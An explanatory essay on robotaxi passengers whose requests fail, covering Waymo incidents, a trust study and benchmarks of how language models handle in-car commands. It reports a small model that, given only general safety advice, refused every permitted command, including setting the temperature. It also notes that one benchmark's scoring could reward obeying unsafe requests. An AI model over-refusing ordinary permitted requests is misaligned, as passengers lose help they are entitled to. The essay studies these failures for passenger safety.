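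The speeding lasted about 20 seconds, according to Moneywise's *‘We’re going to die right here in the Waymo’*, and the couple were offered $120 in free rides. Slade wrote online that he "felt utterly helpless", as Miami Herald's *Waymo Freeway Robotaxis Paused After Rider Says Trip Turned Terrifying* reports. In a longer version of the post, quoted in BroBible's *Waymo Passenger Documents Terrifying Ride As Robotaxi Flees Police*, he wrote that he used robotaxis a lot in the city. He took an Uber home that night, and a month later he told ABC7 that he had used Waymo only once since and didn't want to again.

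ABC7 doesn't mention Slade pressing "Pull over" or calling support, so his ride isn't evidence that the car refused a passenger's command. He may not have had time to do either. An unsigned article, *Why A 120 Dollar Voucher Wont Fix The Absolute Helplessness*, puts the car's speed at 70 mph, fast enough to cover more than 600 metres in 20 seconds. It also claims that a support agent spoke to the couple only after the car had pulled over, and asked whether they wanted to continue their journey. The article is a weak source, but the timing is plausible because 20 seconds is little time for anyone to notice a problem and call the car.

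The "Pull over" button might not have helped anyway, because it makes the car look for a safe place to stop, and this car was already misjudging where it was safe to drive. Slade had the same problem as the Qantas captain, whose aircraft limited his commands because of false data.

His loss of trust was also reasonable. Records showed seven such cases on Bay Area roads in one day that month, according to ABC7, and Waymo recalled the software of almost 4,000 cars. It also restricted its freeway driving while it worked on improvements. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways over construction-zone incidents (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026,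 *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Another recall followed on 20 November. According to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, it covered closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. One Waymo had tried to drive past a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car zigzags across the lanes to slow traffic. Human drivers generally understand this as an order to stay back, even if they have never seen it before.

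### Cars that circle, stop or stay put

Mike Johns was riding in a Waymo that kept driving in circles (Fortune, 2025). At first he thought a friend was playing a prank on him, and only later thought something had gone wrong. A support agent spoke to him through the car's speakers but could do little to stop the circling.

A Waymo carrying Sam Schwartz and his wife stopped about three-tenths of a mile from their San Francisco hotel and wouldn't go on. Business Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Stalls, Rider Advised to Use Uber or Lyft* (2026) reports that a support agent told Schwartz there was a "huge blockage" and suggested he request another ride, "probably Uber or Lyft". But a Waymo spokesperson later said the company had halted the ride because its operations team had learned of a "planned protest activity", according to Benzinga's *Waymo's Solution After Cutting A Ride Short*.

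Both reasons could be true, but they would affect a passenger's trust differently. She can look out the window for a blockage, and if she doesn't see one, she may conclude that the agent is wrong or that the car has broken down. If the agent tells her about a protest that hasn't started yet, an empty street gives her no reason to doubt it. Schwartz seems to have been more amused than frightened, and joked that the episode was an advertisement for Uber. His car had stopped close to his hotel, whereas Slade's was speeding past construction trucks.

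A third Waymo stayed put because two men were blocking it and harassing its passenger, Amina. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* reports that she shouted at one of them to move so the car could continue. The car was right not to drive at a person, but Amina understood why he was standing there and couldn't use that knowledge to get the car out.

Waymo says passengers in such incidents can call 911 or support, change their destination, add stops or pull over, as quoted in Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*. Only the calls would have helped Amina much, since the other options don't get a blocked car moving. A taxi driver might have reversed, or at least sounded the horn when she asked.

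### How common such rides are

These cases can't show how often passengers' commands fail, because news outlets rarely report on robotaxis that pull over promptly. If Waymo's almost 4,000 cars each gave ten rides a day, which is only a guess, they would give about 40,000 rides a day. The seven construction-zone cases would equal about one in 5,700 of a single day's rides. The rate for freeway trips in the Bay Area would be much higher, and that is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to take one.

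The Star-Telegram reports that half a million passengers have used Zoox, so a few dozen complaints would be little evidence of what a typical Zoox ride is like. The companies presumably know how many passengers ask to pull over and how long the cars take to stop, but their instructions to passengers don't include these figures.

Research on ordinary rides is less alarming. *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues, studied 30 people in Guangzhou on their first robotaxi ride, in a car run by the Chinese company Pony.ai. Each ride covered about 15 kilometres and took around 40 minutes. Participants said what they were thinking as they rode and rated their trust in the car from 1 to 7 every two minutes.

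Trust rose over the ride for eleven people, fell for one, stayed constant for two and fluctuated for the other sixteen. Wang and colleagues conclude that trust generally increased, which slightly overstates the result, since more than half of the people had fluctuating trust. People mostly attributed rises in trust to cautious, smooth driving and falls to the car doing something they didn't expect. One found a lane change "very incomprehensible", and another called the car's behaviour "stupid" because it waited behind a stopped vehicle instead of going around.

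That second passenger wanted the car to do something else but had no command for it. The car may have had a good reason to wait, such as traffic in the next lane, or it may have been overcautious. The onboard screen showed what the car had detected and its planned path, but more than half of the comments about the screen were negative. Some people said that it displayed bicycles and tricycles identically, and others that it updated late. Even so, one passenger started watching it again when the traffic got complicated, so passengers seem to look for an explanation when they are worried.

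The study probably makes robotaxis look somewhat better than they are for the public. The participants were 18 to 36 years old, rode outside rush hour and had two researchers in the car with them. They were also in no hurry, and several said that such cautious driving would bother them if they were. Nobody tested what happened when the car didn't do what a passenger asked.

### Refusal, misunderstanding or malfunction

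Suppose the sick passenger on the motorway tells a robotaxi to stop, and it drives on without replying. It may have refused because there is no hard shoulder. It may have misunderstood her, for example by hearing "don't stop here". Or a malfunction may be preventing it from stopping. She can't tell which from the car's movement, yet she should respond differently in each case.

| | What the passenger should do | What the car should tell her |
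|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Wait, or insist if she knows something the car doesn't | Why it isn't stopping and when it will |
| Misunderstanding | Rephrase the command or use a button | What it thinks she asked for |
| Malfunction | Call support at once and keep her seat belt on | That something is wrong and who is dealing with it |

A passenger who mistakes a justified refusal for a malfunction loses trust in a car that is working properly, and she might pull the emergency lever. The opposite mistake leaves her waiting in a car that somebody needs to stop. Johns made a harmless version of this second mistake when he first guessed that his friends were making the car circle.

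A refusal should also affect trust less broadly than a malfunction. If the car refuses to stop in a dangerous place, the passenger learns something about its rules and may trust it more once she understands them. If the car misunderstands her, she has reason to doubt its speech recognition but not its brakes. After a malfunction, it makes sense to distrust the whole car, as the Qantas crew distrusted their aircraft.

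The car can help her tell these situations apart by acknowledging every request. Suppose that one request in 1,000 fails because of a fault, and that one in ten of the others takes more than a minute to carry out. If the car is still driving after a minute, the chance of a fault is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.1} \approx 0.01$$

So a silent car is probably fine, but she can't be sure. Now suppose that the car displays "Looking for a place to stop" for 99% of the requests it has accepted, and never when there is a fault. If a minute passes without that message, the chance of a fault is

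$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.1 \times 0.01} \approx 0.5$$

She then has a very good reason to call support. These numbers are invented, but they show that a routine message is useful even when it fails to appear. The message has to appear only when the car is planning a stop, since she would learn nothing from one that appeared every time she pressed the button.

It is much harder for a car to report its own malfunction. Slade's car presumably hadn't detected a fault, or it wouldn't have sped up. A warning would have to come from a separate system or from a person watching the ride. Support staff also need to know which of the three situations applies before they speak to the passenger.

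Misunderstandings could become more common as passengers start talking to cars instead of pressing buttons. In *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to infer what passengers want from their words, emotional state and situation, using travel scenarios described by 226 adults. On 240 scenarios kept for testing, the model got the goal of the trip right 81% of the time and the preferred driving style 85% of the time. The scenarios were harder than most direct commands because the model had to infer needs that people hadn't fully stated. But a car that acted on such guesses without checking would get the goal wrong on about one trip in five, and its passenger might think it had refused to take her where she wanted to go.

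### Seven ways to answer a spoken command

A language model that receives a spoken command can do more than obey or refuse. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven possible decisions. The researchers wrote 202 scenarios, each with a command, details about the speaker, the state of the car and a list of functions the model could use. Five models had to choose the right decision for each scenario. The table includes the results for two of the models.

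| Decision | When it applies | Scenarios | GPT-4o correct | Gemini 3.1 Pro correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | The command is safe, clear, authorised and possible | 41 | 85.4% | 97.6% |
| Refuse | The function is available, but using it would be unsafe or unauthorised | 57 | 82.5% | 77.2% |
| Clarify | The command is ambiguous or incomplete | 20 | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Require confirmation | The command may be fine but affects safety, access or privacy | 20 | 80.0% | 95.0% |
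| Require manual control | The driver should do it with the car's own controls | 20 | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| Emergency response | There is a medical, safety or driving emergency | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| No tool call | The function isn't available | 28 | 92.9% | 92.9% |

The right response to a command depends on the situation as well as the words. If a passenger in a parked car says "Unlock all doors", the model should ask for confirmation. If a driver at highway speed says "Turn off lane assist", the model should leave this to the driver.

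Gemini 3.1 Pro made the right decision in 89.1% of all scenarios, Gemini Flash in 88.1% and GPT-4o in 83.2%, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Two small Llama models scored 61.4% and 40.1%. The most dangerous error is to carry out a command that the model should have handled differently. The three stronger models did this two or three times each in 161 opportunities, while the better Llama model did it 22 times.

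A model can avoid wrongly carrying out commands by refusing too many. When Afroze and colleagues gave the smallest model only general advice about vehicle safety, it made no such errors, but it refused all 41 commands that it should have obeyed, including a driver's request to set the temperature to 72 degrees in a parked car. With detailed rules, it refused 17 of the 41 and wrongly carried out six other commands. The researchers conclude that a language model isn't safe enough by itself, and that a separate system should check permissions and the state of the car before any command is carried out.

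For passengers, the less dangerous errors matter too. Both Gemini models failed to choose "refuse" in 13 of the 57 scenarios that called for it, but they mostly picked another option that didn't carry out the command. Those choices keep the car safe but give the passenger the wrong idea of why nothing happened. If the model asks her to confirm a command it should have refused, and she does, the car must either do something dangerous or refuse what it just asked her to confirm.

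The scheme separates refusals from unclear or unsupported requests, which is most of what a passenger needs to know. It has no category for malfunctions because it assumes the car works. It also assumes an accurate transcript of what the person said, so it doesn't cover mishearing. It suits ordinary cars better than robotaxis, because a model can't leave anything to manual control in a car without a steering wheel.

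### Refusing unsafe requests in a simulated city

In *VehicleArena*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let language models drive passengers around a simulated city and respond to their requests. A short guide tells the models to refuse any request that compromises safety, such as playing a video or opening a door or the boot while driving. The model should broadcast a warning with a clear reason and politely explain to the passenger why it can't help. It should also suggest an alternative, such as stopping before opening the door or playing music instead of a video.

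The simulator blocks the doors, boot and video while the car is moving, regardless of the model's output. This is the kind of separate check Afroze and colleagues recommend. The guide was optional, and the nine models opened it in only 18 of 1,008 cases (112 tasks each), perhaps because the simulated passengers rarely asked for anything dangerous.

VehicleArena also separates requests that a car can't fulfil from attempts that fail. If the car lacks the equipment, the model gets an explicit message that the function isn't available. The scoring then accepts a truthful refusal but not a promise to act. However, the scoring apparently has no category for refusals on safety grounds, so a model that correctly kept a door shut could lose marks for an unmet request. Developers who trained models on these scores would be rewarding them for obeying unsafe requests.

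Neither project measured how people react. Afroze and colleagues had no human participants, and VehicleArena uses another language model to play the passengers. A simulated passenger can repeat a request or cancel it, but its behaviour is poor evidence of whether a real person would feel trapped.

Obeying passengers also made some trips late in the simulation. When Yang and colleagues removed the passenger, one model, Kimi-K3, completed 60% of trips on time instead of 48%, and another completed 63% instead of 50%. In about four in ten of the trips that failed only with a passenger aboard, the car had obeyed a request to drive slowly and run out of time. The deadlines were strict, normally allowing only ten seconds more than the simulator's own driver needed. A real passenger who asked for 20 km/h in fog would probably be happy to arrive a minute late, and the car could tell her about the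 delay before slowing down.
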